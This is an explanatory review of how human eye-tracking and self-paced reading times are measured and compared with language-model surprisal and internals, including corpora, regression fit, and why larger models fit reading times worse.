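# Human reading signals as a guide to interpreting and aligning language models

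## What do eye trackers record, and what can it be compared with in a language model?

In reading research, eye trackers record where a person's eyes rest on a text, in what order and for how long. Psychologists have used these recordings for decades, assuming that the eyes stay longer where understanding takes more work. A language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) also processes a text piece by piece, and researchers can compare the numbers it computes at each word with human reading times. Some researchers also propose using reading times as a human standard for interpreting language models (working out what happens inside them) and aligning them (getting them to behave as people want).

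### Eye movements in reading

The eyes do not glide along a line of text. They stop on one spot, then jump to another. The stop is a fixation and the jump is a saccade, and readers take in very little during the jump, as Jakobi, Reich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Eye-tracking-while-reading*, a survey of the available recordings. An average fixation lasts 220 to 250 milliseconds whatever the language, according to Hollenstein, Pirovano and colleagues (2021) in *Multilingual Language Models Predict Human Reading Behavior*. Readers skip many words altogether, short ones especially. Some saccades also go backwards, to earlier words, and reading researchers call these regressions. (The statistical method of the same name is unrelated.)

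*OneStop* (Berzak, Malmaud and colleagues, 2025) recorded the eye movements of 360 native English speakers reading newspaper articles. In ordinary reading, the average fixation lasted 192 ms, a little less than the usual figure. Readers skipped 55% of the words on the first pass and never looked directly at 36%. About 23% of saccades went backwards.

The tracker in that study recorded the position of one eye a thousand times a second, with an average error of about seven tenths of a letter's width. Software then groups the samples into fixations and assigns each fixation to a word. Both steps involve choices. A program that ignores any stop under 150 ms will find different fixations from one with a 50 ms limit, as Jakobi and colleagues point out, so two laboratories can get somewhat different reading times from the same recording.

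### Four reading measures

There is no single "time spent on a word", because readers leave words and come back to them. Take an invented reader and an invented sentence, "The old clock in the hall chimed thirteen times", and suppose that the fixations go like this:

| Order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | old | clock | hall | chimed | thirteen | thirteen | chimed | thirteen | times | thirteen |
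| ms | 200 | 210 | 220 | 190 | 240 | 180 | 170 | 150 | 230 | 130 |

The reader stumbles at "thirteen", since clocks do not strike thirteen, looks back at "chimed", returns, goes on to "times", and then checks "thirteen" once more. Four measures of "thirteen" follow from the table:

- First fixation duration is the length of the first fixation on the word: 240 ms.
- Gaze duration is the sum of all fixations on the word before the eyes first leave it: 240 + 180 = 420 ms.
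- Go-past time runs from the first fixation on the word until the eyes move beyond it, and includes looks back at earlier words: 240 + 180 + 170 + 150 = 740 ms.
- Total reading time is the sum of all fixations on the word, including later returns: 240 + 180 + 150 + 130 = 700 ms.

For "chimed", the first three measures are all 190 ms, and total reading time is 190 + 170 = 360 ms. The 170 ms look back counts towards the go-past time of "thirteen" and the total reading time of "chimed". The reader never fixated "The", "in" or the second "the", so those words have no durations. Researchers usually leave such words out of that reader's data instead of entering a zero.

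In a simpler, real example from Hollenstein and colleagues, one reader fixated the name "Mary" for 233 ms, looked away, and later came back for another 198 ms. First fixation duration and gaze duration are both 233 ms, and total reading time is 431 ms. Researchers call the first two early measures and associate them with recognising the word. They call total reading time a late measure and associate it more with fitting the word into the sentence. Go-past time reflects some of both, because it includes any rereading the word prompted before the reader moved past it.

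### The main corpora, and self-paced reading

Recording readers is slow and expensive, so most comparisons with language models reuse a few public corpora. The details below come mainly from Jakobi and colleagues and from *The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026), which analysed the English part of all five corpora.

| Corpus | Readers | Text | Particulars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provo | 84 native English speakers | 55 short passages, about 2,700 words | Other people guessed each word from the text before it |
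| GECO | 14 English monolinguals, 19 Dutch–English bilinguals | A whole Agatha Christie novel, over 54,000 words in English | Few readers, very long text |
| MECO | 1,189 native speakers across 22 languages | 12 encyclopedic texts per language | The English sample in the first wave has 46 readers |
| ZuCo | 12 in the first release, 18 in the second | Single sentences from Wikipedia and film reviews | Includes simultaneous recordings of electrical brain activity |
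| OneStop | 360 native English speakers | 30 *Guardian* articles, original and simplified | Half the readers saw a comprehension question before the text |

GECO's word averages are noisier than Provo's, though there are far more of them. In Riccio and Maturo's analysis, the median word has usable first-pass data from only 7 readers in GECO, against 49 in Provo. MECO's use for comparing languages is limited because only five of its twelve texts were translated across languages. Each research team wrote the other seven in its own language on similar topics, according to *Quantifying word informativeness and its impact on eye-movement reading behavior*.

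Self-paced reading needs no eye tracker. The text appears on a screen one word at a time, the reader presses a button for the next word, and the computer records the time between presses. In the common "moving window" version, each word appears at its place in the line while the rest of the text stays masked. Natural Stories, the best-known corpus of this kind, contains reading times from 181 readers for ten stories. The method is cheap and gives a single reading time per word, but the reader cannot skip a word or go back. The reader also cannot glimpse the next word from the corner of the eye, which people do constantly in ordinary reading.

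### How a language model arrives at a probability

A language model divides text into tokens, which are whole words or, for rarer words, pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The smallest version of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that reading researchers still use a great deal, has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each vector. The largest version has 48 layers.

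Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a feed-forward network. At each position in the text, an attention head computes weights for that position and the earlier ones. The weights add up to 1, and the head copies in a mixture of information from those positions in proportion to their weights. At "chimed", for instance, one head might put most of its weight on "clock" and so copy information about the subject of the sentence to the position of its verb. The feed-forward network works on each position separately and computes a change to the vector there. Both parts add their output to the existing vector, so the vector changes step by step through the layers.

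After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 for GPT-2), and a function with the name softmax turns the scores $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 3, 2 and 0, their probabilities of coming next would be about 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. A model normally produces next-token probabilities only after its final layer, but two techniques, the logit lens and the tuned lens, show what it would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer.

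Some transformers use the words on both sides of each position. BERT, one of the models that Hollenstein and colleagues studied, does this, so it draws on text that a person reading the same sentence would not have reached yet.

### Surprisal and surprisal theory

The number that researchers most often take from a language model is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a word in its context:

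$$s(w) = -\log_2 P(w \mid \text{earlier words})$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A word with probability 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and a word with probability 1/64 has 6. A word that was certain to come has 0, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. When a word consists of several tokens, researchers add up the surprisals of the tokens: two tokens with probability 1/8 each give 3 + 3 = 6 bits. (Many papers use natural logarithms instead, and then the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.)

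Surprisal theory holds that the time a reader needs for a word rises linearly with the word's surprisal. *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* (Hale, 2001) introduced the idea, using probabilities from a small grammar. Its main example was "The horse raced past the barn fell", which is about a horse that someone raced past the barn. English speakers take "raced" for the main verb until "fell" rules that out. With Hale's grammar, surprisal is at most 1 bit for each word before "fell" and 5.9 bits at "fell".

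Why should difficulty follow the logarithm of the probability and not, say, the probability itself? Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, gave an argument. Suppose that a reader keeps all possible interpretations of the sentence in play and gives each a probability. A new word rules some of them out. If the survivors had 1/4 of the probability between them, each survivor's probability must now rise fourfold so that they add up to 1 again. Levy equates the difficulty of the word with the size of this update, and measures the size by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

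$$\sum_T P_{\text{new}}(T)\,\log_2 \frac{P_{\text{new}}(T)}{P_{\text{old}}(T)}$$

Here $T$ runs over the surviving interpretations. The ratio is 4 for every one of them, so the sum is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, which is the surprisal of a word with probability 1/4. The same cancellation makes the sum equal the surprisal for any word probability.

It follows that a reader's representations of grammar and meaning, whatever their form, affect difficulty only through the probability of the word. Levy describes this as a causal bottleneck. If it held exactly, and if a model's probabilities were the same as the reader's, nothing in the model except its output probabilities could help predict reading times. If the inner layers do help, at least one of these two assumptions is wrong, but it may not be obvious which.

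The straight-line relationship between surprisal and reading time has held up fairly well. On a rival view, prediction gives readers a head start on likely words, so reading time falls in proportion to probability. Words with probabilities of 1/1,000 and 1/10,000 should then take almost the same time to read, whereas surprisal theory predicts that the second takes longer because its surprisal is 3.3 bits higher. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024) compared the two views in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, using more than 2.2 million data points from six English datasets. A straight line in surprisal predicted new data better than a straight line in probability and, overall, better than the curves they tried. However, its margin over gentle curves was small, and one dataset favoured a slight upward curve. They also don't regard surprisal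 as the only source of reading difficulty.

Surprisal has a modest effect on reading times. Using surprisal from GPT-2, Berzak and colleagues found that each bit adds 1.2 ms to first fixation duration, 2.3 ms to gaze duration and 6.7 ms to total reading time. An increase from 2 bits to 6 therefore adds about 9 ms to an average gaze duration of 215 ms. By comparison, one extra letter adds 3.5 ms.

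The theory is about the reader's own probabilities, which nobody can observe, so tests of it use a language model's probabilities instead. Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) note in *Probing for Reading Times* that the result depends on how closely the model's probabilities match the reader's.

### Fit to reading times

Long words take longer to read, and so do rare words. Both also tend to have high surprisal, so a plain correlation between surprisal and reading time would prove little. Researchers instead fit two statistical regressions, equations that predict a word's reading time from a weighted sum of its properties. The baseline contains the word's length and frequency, and the same properties for the preceding word or two, because effort on one word often spills over onto the next:

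$$\text{time} = b_0 + b_1\,\text{length} + b_2\,\text{frequency} + (\text{the same for preceding words}) + \text{error}$$

The other regression has all of this plus surprisal. The fit of surprisal to reading times is how much the second regression improves on the first. This improvement is usually measured in log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability (strictly, the probability density) that a regression gives to the times readers actually took.

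Suppose that readers took 250 ms over a word, the baseline predicted 230, and the typical error is 50 ms. If errors are bell-shaped, the baseline's penalty for missing by 20 ms is $20^2/(2 \times 50^2) = 0.08$ nats. If the regression with surprisal predicted 240, its penalty is $10^2/(2 \times 50^2) = 0.02$ nats. The gain on this word is therefore 0.06 nats, or 60 millinats. On some other words surprisal will make the prediction worse and the gain will be negative, so the gain has to be averaged over many words. Those words must not have been used to fit the equations, because adding a variable always improves the fit to the data used for fitting or leaves it unchanged.

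Riccio and Maturo made this calculation for eight English corpora and ten models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. They split each corpus into ten parts, keeping each text or passage whole, and predicted each part from the other nine. Surprisal improved the prediction in 79 of the 80 pairings of corpus and model. The average gain was 5.94 millinats per word, meaning the regression gave about 0.6% more probability to the observed times. This gain is tiny for any one word but adds up to hundreds of nats over the roughly 82,000 words in the analysis. All ten models are small by current standards, with at most 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), so the figure can't be used to predict how today's strongest systems would do.

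This gain is measured relative to a baseline. The more the baseline includes, the less is left for surprisal to explain, so it is risky to compare millinats across papers. The method can be used with any added number, such as the surprisal at an intermediate layer or the weight that an attention head puts on a word. Tsipidi and colleagues added the whole vector from a layer, which contains hundreds of numbers, and used a penalty to keep the regression from fitting noise.

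### Three proposed uses

Researchers mean three different things when they call reading data a guide to language models, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

The method above extends most directly to measurements of a model's internals. If numbers from one layer or attention head fit reading times better than numbers from another, that might show where in the model something like human processing takes place. *Eyettention II* (Deng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists such comparisons among the existing uses of eye-movement data, as a way to study how human and machine language processing differ.

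Software that explains a model's answer often highlights the words that supposedly mattered most, and researchers could compare these with the words that readers looked at longest. Agreement would bear on the explanation's plausibility (how convincing it is to people), which differs from its faithfulness (how accurately it reflects what the model did).

A third use of eye movements is in training models. Jakobi and colleagues describe several ways to do this: adding a vector that encodes the eye movements to each word's vector, giving less attention to words with short total reading times, or feeding the words to the model in the order in which a reader fixated them. Such models have done better on tasks such as recognising the sentiment of a text. That could happen even if their inner workings have nothing in common with human reading, because long fixations point to useful words. For alignment,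 the natural place to use gaze is the reward model, which learns from human choices to score responses and whose scores are then used to train a language model. But nobody has eye movements for most of the texts that a language model handles, so many of these proposals depend on synthetic gaze, meaning fixation measures that a trained model predicts from the text alone.

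## Why use fixation times as a standard, and what does a long fixation show?

Anyone who proposes reading times as a guide to language models relies, openly or not, on an argument with four steps:

1. Fixation times measure something about human processing that people can interpret.
2. Some quantity inside a language model varies with these times word by word.
3. The match tells us what that part of the model does.
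4. A closer match makes the model easier to understand, or its output better suited to readers.

Most experiments concern the second step. A recent example is *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026). Mamba is a language model that, unlike a transformer, keeps a running summary of the text and revises it at each token. Its layers compute timesteps, numbers that set how much each new token changes the summary. The paper compared these timesteps with the self-paced reading times in Natural Stories and the eye movements of 180 OneStop readers, and found that they help predict how long people spend on a word.

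They also describe the timestep as Mamba's "processing time", which already leans towards the third step. But Mamba does the same amount of arithmetic for every token, whatever the timestep, so this isn't a time in the way that a fixation has a duration. To conclude that a large timestep marks a token that is hard for Mamba, one needs an argument beyond the correlation. (Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2, which relates the model's layers to human reading, needs one too.)

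Using fixation times to interpret a language model depends on knowing what a long fixation means. Otherwise, a model quantity that correlates with fixation times has no clear meaning either.

### Why reading times appeal to researchers

Comprehension tests measure understanding after the reading is done. Someone who reads a 109-word paragraph, the average length in OneStop, and then answers one question gives a single right or wrong answer, whereas an eye tracker records a time for every word the person looked at. Shubi, Meiri and colleagues (2024) draw this contrast in *Fine-Grained Prediction of Reading Comprehension from Eye Movements*, arguing that answers to a few questions cannot trace comprehension as it unfolds.

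Measuring fixation times also doesn't require readers to explain anything. People who mark the words that mattered to them must reconstruct their own thinking, and they may do it badly. Even an ordinary comprehension question can change how people read, so Mézière, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Using Eye Movements From a “Read-Only” Task to Predict Text Comprehension*, recorded the eye movements of people whose only task was to read.

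Researchers can also draw on decades of theory about eye movements in reading. *A Spatio-Temporal Point Process for Fine-Grained Modeling of Reading Behavior* (Re, Opedal and colleagues, 2025) dates the premise that eye movements directly reflect comprehension to around 1980. If part of a model matches a reading measure, researchers can hope to apply what psychologists have since learned about that measure to that part of the model. *Every word counts* (Brandl and Hollenstein, 2022) describes comparing fixation durations with the importance a model gives to words as an interpretability tool.

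### Important, hard or understood?

A road sign might read, "This bridge is not safe for agricultural machinery." For a farmer on a tractor, "not" matters more than any other word. But it is short and common, and readers often skip such words. They will probably look much longer at "agricultural", which has twelve letters.

A word that readers don't fixate may still contribute to the meaning, because they can often make out a short word from the corner of the eye or guess it. *Modeling Human Reading with Neural Attention* (2016) reports that readers in the Dundee corpus of English eye movements skipped about 40% of the words without apparent harm to their understanding. This is a problem for researchers who call fixation durations "human attention" and compare them with the weights that a model gives to words, because they are treating a long fixation as a sign of importance.

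The difficulty interpretation, which surprisal theory uses, is that a long fixation shows the word took more work to read. This interpretation has the best support of the three, since rare words, unexpected words and harder texts all lengthen fixations. But a difficult word isn't necessarily important. An unfamiliar surname, for example, can be hard to read and matter very little to the story.

A long fixation can be a sign that the reader is working out what a sentence means, but it can also be a sign of confusion. Mézière and colleagues describe an experiment in which children read sentences that invite a wrong first interpretation. Those who spent extra time rereading the ambiguous part did better on a question about it. The reader who stumbled over a clock that chimed thirteen times had a go-past time of 740 ms at "thirteen", but that number doesn't show whether the sentence made sense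 to the reader in the end.

More recent work treats each fixation as a decision. In *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior* (2026), a simulated reader chooses where to fixate within a word, where to go next in the sentence, and whether to reread part of the text. At each of these three levels, it learns to choose the actions with the greatest expected benefit after accounting for time and mental effort. The researchers also measured people's eye movements and comprehension when they had 30, 60 or 90 seconds to read a text. If this account is roughly right, a short fixation may mean that the word is easy or that the reader is in a hurry.

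### Length, frequency, spillover and skipping

Much of the variation in reading times is unrelated to prediction or meaning. In the OneStop estimates, five extra letters add 17.5 ms to gaze duration, about as much as making the word two hundred times less probable. Word frequency has a separate effect, and the eye muscles impose a delay between saccades.

Because the effort of reading a word can spill over to later words, a long fixation on "times" may reflect the effort of reading "thirteen". Re and colleagues tested a model in which every earlier fixation could influence the current one. It predicted fixation durations no better than a model that used only the previous two, which suggests that spillover is short-lived.

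Their study is unusual because it models individual fixations instead of totals for each word. It uses data from MECO's 46 English readers to model when each fixation starts, where it lands and how long it lasts. Among the models of the eyes' path that had no information about the words, the best used earlier fixations, a general drift to the right and the individual reader's habits. It gave the true next fixation more than eleven times the probability density given by a baseline that scattered fixations at random. Adding word length raised that density by about another 4%, while adding most other word properties, including surprisal, raised it by less than 2%.

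Surprisal did little better at predicting fixation durations. When Re and colleagues averaged gaze durations across readers, as many studies do, word properties such as length, frequency and surprisal improved the prediction by 23 to 37 millinats per word. When they kept each reader's gaze durations separate, the gain was at most 3 millinats. They infer that effects in the literature may look larger than they would in the raw data, and that surprisal theory does not explain fine-grained eye movements well.

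However, averaging alone would produce such a difference. The mean of 46 readers contains much less random variation than a single reader's time, so an effect of the same few milliseconds stands out more clearly. If the readers' random variation were fully independent, the gain per data point could grow up to 46-fold, so a roughly tenfold difference doesn't prove that the effect is an artefact. It does show that the length of a single fixation reveals little about the word being read. Re and colleagues add that surprisal theory concerns the effort needed to process a word and makes no direct predictions about how the eyes are controlled.

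Skipping causes a different problem. Suppose ten people read two words, and everyone who looks at either word spends 200 ms on it. Six people skip the first word and two skip the second. If researchers leave out the skips, both words average 200 ms. If they count each skip as 0 ms, the averages are 80 ms and 160 ms, so the second word seems to take twice as long. If the second word also has higher surprisal, a regression will attribute the difference to surprisal.

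*On the Effect of Anticipation on Reading Times* (2022) gave skipped words a reading time of zero in its main eye-tracking analyses and acknowledged that skipping alone could have produced the results. In a separate analysis of skipping in the Dundee corpus, the model's entropy (its uncertainty about the next word before seeing it) predicted which words people skipped, and surprisal added nothing significant. This makes sense because readers decide whether to skip a word before looking straight at it. Skip rates may therefore explain a good deal of what some studies credit to surprisal, but how much depends on how each study treats skipped words. Leaving skipped words out is also a problem, because the remaining times come only from people who stopped at the word, perhaps because they found it harder.

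### Do eye movements predict comprehension?

Eye movements reveal to some extent which readers understood a text, as we would expect if long fixations showed understanding. Mézière and colleagues had 62 adults read three short stories with no further task and six that they then retold aloud. On average, the participants recalled about 28% of the facts and events. Reading speed and eye movements from the stories without a task together explained 36% of the variance in recall for three of the retold stories, compared with 10% for speed alone. For the other three, speed and eye movements together explained 26%.

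Longer reading times can go with better or worse comprehension, depending on the test. People who read more slowly and had longer total reading times recalled more, but so did people with shorter average fixations and fewer regressions. In earlier work by the same group, longer total reading times went with lower scores on the Gray Oral Reading Test, and faster readers did better on two other tests. A webcam study also linked longer reading to wrong answers.

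Predicting whether one person has understood one passage is much harder. Shubi and colleagues tried to predict which of OneStop's 19,440 answers to multiple-choice questions were right. They scored predictions by balanced accuracy, which averages the prediction success rates for right answers and for wrong answers, so always guessing "right" scores 50%. The crucial comparison was with a model that received the paragraph and question but no eye movements, because such a model can still learn which questions people find difficult.

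*EyeBench* (Shubi, Reich and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to several corpora and other tasks. Its main score for comprehension is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 50 again being chance level.

| Task | Score | Text only | Best with eye movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneStop, ordinary reading (Shubi and colleagues) | Balanced accuracy | 58.7 | 59.2 |
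| OneStop, question shown first (Shubi and colleagues) | Balanced accuracy | 57.1 | 58.0 |
| OneStop comprehension (EyeBench) | AUROC | 61.1 | 62.9 |
| SB-SAT comprehension (EyeBench) | AUROC | 55.9 | 57.4 |
| PoTeC comprehension (EyeBench) | AUROC | 56.3 | 59.0 |

Eye movements add between half a point and three points. Reading speed alone scores 49.6 on OneStop in EyeBench, which is no better than chance. A newer model in *LEXIC* (Lee, Go and colleagues, 2026) scores slightly higher without running the text through a language model. It combines fixations with word length and frequency, and reached an AUROC of 52.9 on new texts and 55.4 on new readers. Adding GPT-2 surprisal changed these scores by less than one point.

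These weak results could have several explanations. About 81% of answers in ordinary reading were right, which leaves few failures to learn from, and a reader who guesses will be right about one time in four. Better models might also extract more from the same recordings. The recordings do seem to contain far more information about what kind of reader someone is than about whether that person understood a particular paragraph. On an EyeBench task that appears to be dyslexia detection, the best model with eye movements scores 83.4, compared with 50.1 for text alone.

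### The same text with another goal

*Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements* (2024) reports that OneStop readers who saw the question before the paragraph read faster on average and answered 86.9% of questions correctly, compared with 81.2% for ordinary readers. They did better in less time because they knew what to look for. What is important in a text also depends on the reader's goal, so a date matters to someone whose question is about it.

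In Mézière and colleagues' experiment, expecting to retell a story slowed reading by about 14% and lengthened total reading times by about 9%. First fixations were only 3% longer, so much of the extra time came from looking at the words again.

*The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times* (2024) notes that people read a text faster the second time. If a language model has the first copy of the text in its context, its surprisal on the second copy falls almost to zero and no longer predicts how long people take to reread it. Surprisal computed without the first copy still predicts rereading times, so people evidently don't remember a paragraph the way a model can retrieve it from its context.

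### Whose reading would be the standard?

Readers differ even when the text and the goal stay the same. Brandl and Hollenstein compared total reading times for native speakers of 13 languages with the attention weights in the first layer of multilingual BERT. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when both put the words in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated, ranged from 0.27 for English to 0.57 for Greek. Differences between readers may not explain this whole range, because the texts and how well the model handles each language also differ.

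The English texts that all the groups read allow a cleaner comparison. On those texts, the correlation was 0.26 for native English speakers and 0.30 to 0.34 for the others. People who skipped more words matched the model less, and among the readers of English, people with larger vocabularies also matched it less (a correlation of −0.42). This is probably because first-layer attention spreads widely over the sentence, as do the fixations of a careful reader who skips little. A developer could therefore get a closer match by recruiting less fluent readers, without changing the model.

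The choice of readers can also affect which layers seem most human. Hayakawa and Saggion (2026), in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, studied 1,001 people reading English as a foreign language, and compared the quarter with the highest vocabulary scores with the quarter with the lowest. They used the logit lens to obtain surprisal at every layer of 12 open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They then computed where the fit to reading times was concentrated:

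$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_k k\,G_k}{N \sum_k G_k}$$

Here $N$ is the number of layers and $G_k$ is the gain in log-likelihood from surprisal at layer $k$. In a model with four layers and gains of 1, 3, 3 and 1, the depth is $20/32$, or 0.625.

For gaze duration, the depth was greater for readers with small vocabularies in 10 of the 12 models. Hayakawa and Saggion suggest that these readers may rely more on context to recognise words, and deeper layers tend to encode more context. But the average difference was only 0.024, or about two layers in a model with 80, and two of the Gemma models account for nearly two thirds of it. For total reading time, there was almost no difference. The result is too small to support a theory of how weaker readers differ, but it is a reason to report who the readers were.

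Averaging everyone's fixation times still leaves open whose reading should be the standard, because the average depends on whom the researchers recruited. Brandl and Hollenstein's participants were all university students, most of them under 30. OneStop's participants were adult native speakers without cognitive impairments. For a tool that simplifies English for learners, the natural standard is how those learners read. A general-purpose chatbot has no obvious audience, and a developer who wants it to suit children or older people would first need recordings of how they read.

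## Do more capable language models predict reading times better?

For several years, they did. *Predictive power of word surprisal for reading times* (Goodkind and Bicknell, 2018) compared n-gram models, which estimate a word's probability from counts of short word sequences, with LSTMs, a type of neural network that preceded transformers. The better a model predicted the next word, the better its surprisal fitted reading times. Later studies with small transformers mostly agreed. Surprisal theory gave reason to hope for this result, which was also convenient because developers were already improving their models' predictions.

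The usual measure of how well a language model predicts the next word is perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the model's average surprisal in bits. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model with an average surprisal of 5 bits has a perplexity of 32, which is the uncertainty of a choice among 32 equally likely words.

### The reversal

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 transformers from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used self-paced reading times from Natural Stories and go-past times from the Dundee corpus, in which ten people read 67 newspaper editorials. In every family and on both corpora, the smallest model fit the reading times best, and the fit worsened with each increase in size, even though the larger models had lower perplexity.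 Five of the six trends were statistically significant. The sixth, for GPT-2 on Natural Stories, was based on only four models and was not significant (p = 0.07).

Models that fit reading times less well can still predict them, as Riccio and Maturo found with models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Lower perplexity also does not always mean a worse fit. The two smallest OPT models had lower perplexity than GPT-2 models of about the same size, and they usually fitted reading times better too.

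The trend also appears in garden-path sentences such as Hale's example, "The horse raced past the barn fell." Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty in language comprehension* that larger models underpredict the slowdown in such sentences more than smaller models do.

### A name that the model knows and the reader doesn't

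Oh and Schuler sorted the words by grammatical category to see where surprisal from the larger models predicted reading times poorly. Proper names were among the two categories with the worst fit for every model family on both corpora, and other nouns and adjectives also fit poorly. People spent longer on these words than the regressions predicted, and the gap grew with model size. The average surprisal of these words was typically more than 2 bits lower in the largest models than in the smallest.

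Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, give the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo". Many readers have never known where Presley was born, or have forgotten. Suppose that such a reader needs 2 ms for each bit of surprisal, and compare "Tupelo" with an ordinary "because" elsewhere in the text. All the numbers are invented:

| | Reader | Small model | Large model |
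|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Tupelo" | 1/1,024 | 1/256 | 1/2 |
| Surprisal of "Tupelo" | 10 bits | 8 bits | 1 bit |
| Surprisal of "because" | 4 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| Extra time on "Tupelo" | 20 ms | 19.2 ms predicted | 3.1 ms predicted |
| Extra time on "because" | 8 ms | 9.6 ms predicted | 12.2 ms predicted |

The predictions come from a regression that fits a single rate, in milliseconds per bit, to both words. The rate with the smallest squared error is 2.4 for the small model and about 3.1 for the large one. The higher rate offsets some of the effect of the large model's low surprisal at "Tupelo", but not nearly enough, and it makes the prediction for "because" too long.

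The real data showed both kinds of error. With surprisal from larger models, the regressions predicted reading times that were too short for names and too long for some function words, such as conjunctions and modal verbs ("might", "should"), whose surprisal hardly depends on model size.

Oh and Linzen also give a real example from the Provo corpus, in which the next word was the surname of the astronomer Carrington. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, gave high probabilities to several astronomers' names, including the right one. Oh and Linzen compare these predictions with the guesses of 41 people to illustrate how much more factual knowledge the model has than an average reader.

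### Rare words and the amount of training text

Names are mostly rare words, and rarity seems to be the more general explanation. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation* (Oh, Yue and Schuler, 2024) added the Pythia family, for a total of 25 models, and used four English corpora. The study divided the words of each corpus into fifths by frequency, and in all four the disadvantage of larger models was greatest in the rarest fifth. The baseline included word frequency, so a missing control for frequency can't account for the result.

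The Pythia models are useful for this work because they all saw the same text in the same order, and their developers saved copies of each model, known as checkpoints, throughout training. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, Oh and Schuler (2023) followed eight of these models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Most fit reading times best after 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens, and at that point size made no systematic difference. After all 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens, the fit worsened with each increase in model size.

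They also trained much smaller transformers. Among the smallest, larger models fitted reading times better, and the relation reversed only above a certain size. This largely reconciles the early findings with the later ones, because the early studies used small models trained on comparatively little text.

The checkpoints show that all the models learn to predict frequent words early in training. They then learn to predict rare words, and up to about step 1,000 this improves the fit to reading times, because people also find some rare words more predictable than others. After that, the models keep getting better at predicting rare words, with the larger ones improving fastest, and the regressions increasingly underestimate how long people take to read these words.

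According to Oh and Linzen, an English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by age 12, whereas Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. But the fit to reading times peaks at two billion tokens, which is already well over ten times the child's total. If only the amount of text mattered, the peak should come sooner, so models presumably also learn different things than people do from the same amount of text.

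Memory for the current text may be another cause. When Oh, Yue and Schuler let the Pythia models use only the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens, the surprisal of rare words rose most for the larger models, which had evidently relied more on distant context. Even with nine tokens, the larger models still predicted rare words better than the smaller ones. *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like* (2022) reports that restricting a model's access to earlier words improves its fit to reading times, as one would expect if readers forget much of the exact wording. But Oh and Linzen cite a study in which human-like forgetting made the fit worse.

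### Did the test texts leak into training?

Memorisation had to be ruled out as an explanation for the inverse trend. Most of the texts in reading corpora are available online, so models might have been trained on them. If larger models memorise more, they would assign these texts unnaturally low surprisal, and the trend would reflect a flaw in the test.

Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, searched Pythia's training text and an open reconstruction of GPT-2's for passages from five English reading corpora. For each passage, they looked for the longest run of tokens that also occurred in the training text. Only Provo, whose passages are short, had passages that occurred in full, and most of these appeared fewer than ten times among billions of tokens.

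They then trained three new models, with 28, 70 and 162 million parameters, on about 21 billion tokens of text that shared no run of more than 11 tokens with any passage. The larger models still fitted reading times worse on all five corpora. Finally, they trained the models on the test texts for a few more steps to simulate leakage. Fit worsened most for the larger models, so severe leakage would exaggerate the inverse trend.

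The second experiment is more convincing because it shows the trend in models that can't have memorised the passages, so leakage isn't needed to produce it. A search for exact matches would miss paraphrases, and nobody outside the companies behind today's leading systems can run one on their undisclosed training data.

### Do readers predict like an n-gram model?

The explanations so far describe what large models do too well. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, start from the reader instead. They propose that predictability affects ordinary reading mainly through short word sequences. A bigram model, for example, looks only at the previous word:

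$$P(\text{Tupelo} \mid \text{of}) = \frac{\text{count of "of Tupelo"}}{\text{count of "of"}}$$

If a collection of text contained "of" ten million times and "of Tupelo" a hundred times, the probability of "Tupelo" after "of" would be 1/100,000 and its surprisal 16.6 bits. The name "Elvis Presley" doesn't affect the result because it is outside the two-word window. A trigram model uses two previous words, and a unigram model uses none, so its surprisal depends only on word frequency.

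Michaelov and Levy argue that readers' predictions must often rest on something shallower than a full understanding of the sentence so far, because readers have little time to work the previous word into the sentence before their eyes prepare to leave the current one. Readers usually spend less than 250 ms on a word, and the eyes need at least 110 ms to prepare a jump. Michaelov and Levy therefore estimate that preparation for leaving a word begins no more than 450 ms after the eyes landed on the word before it. At that point the brain is still producing the N400, an electrical response that occurs 300 to 500 ms after someone meets a word and that researchers associate with activating its meaning.

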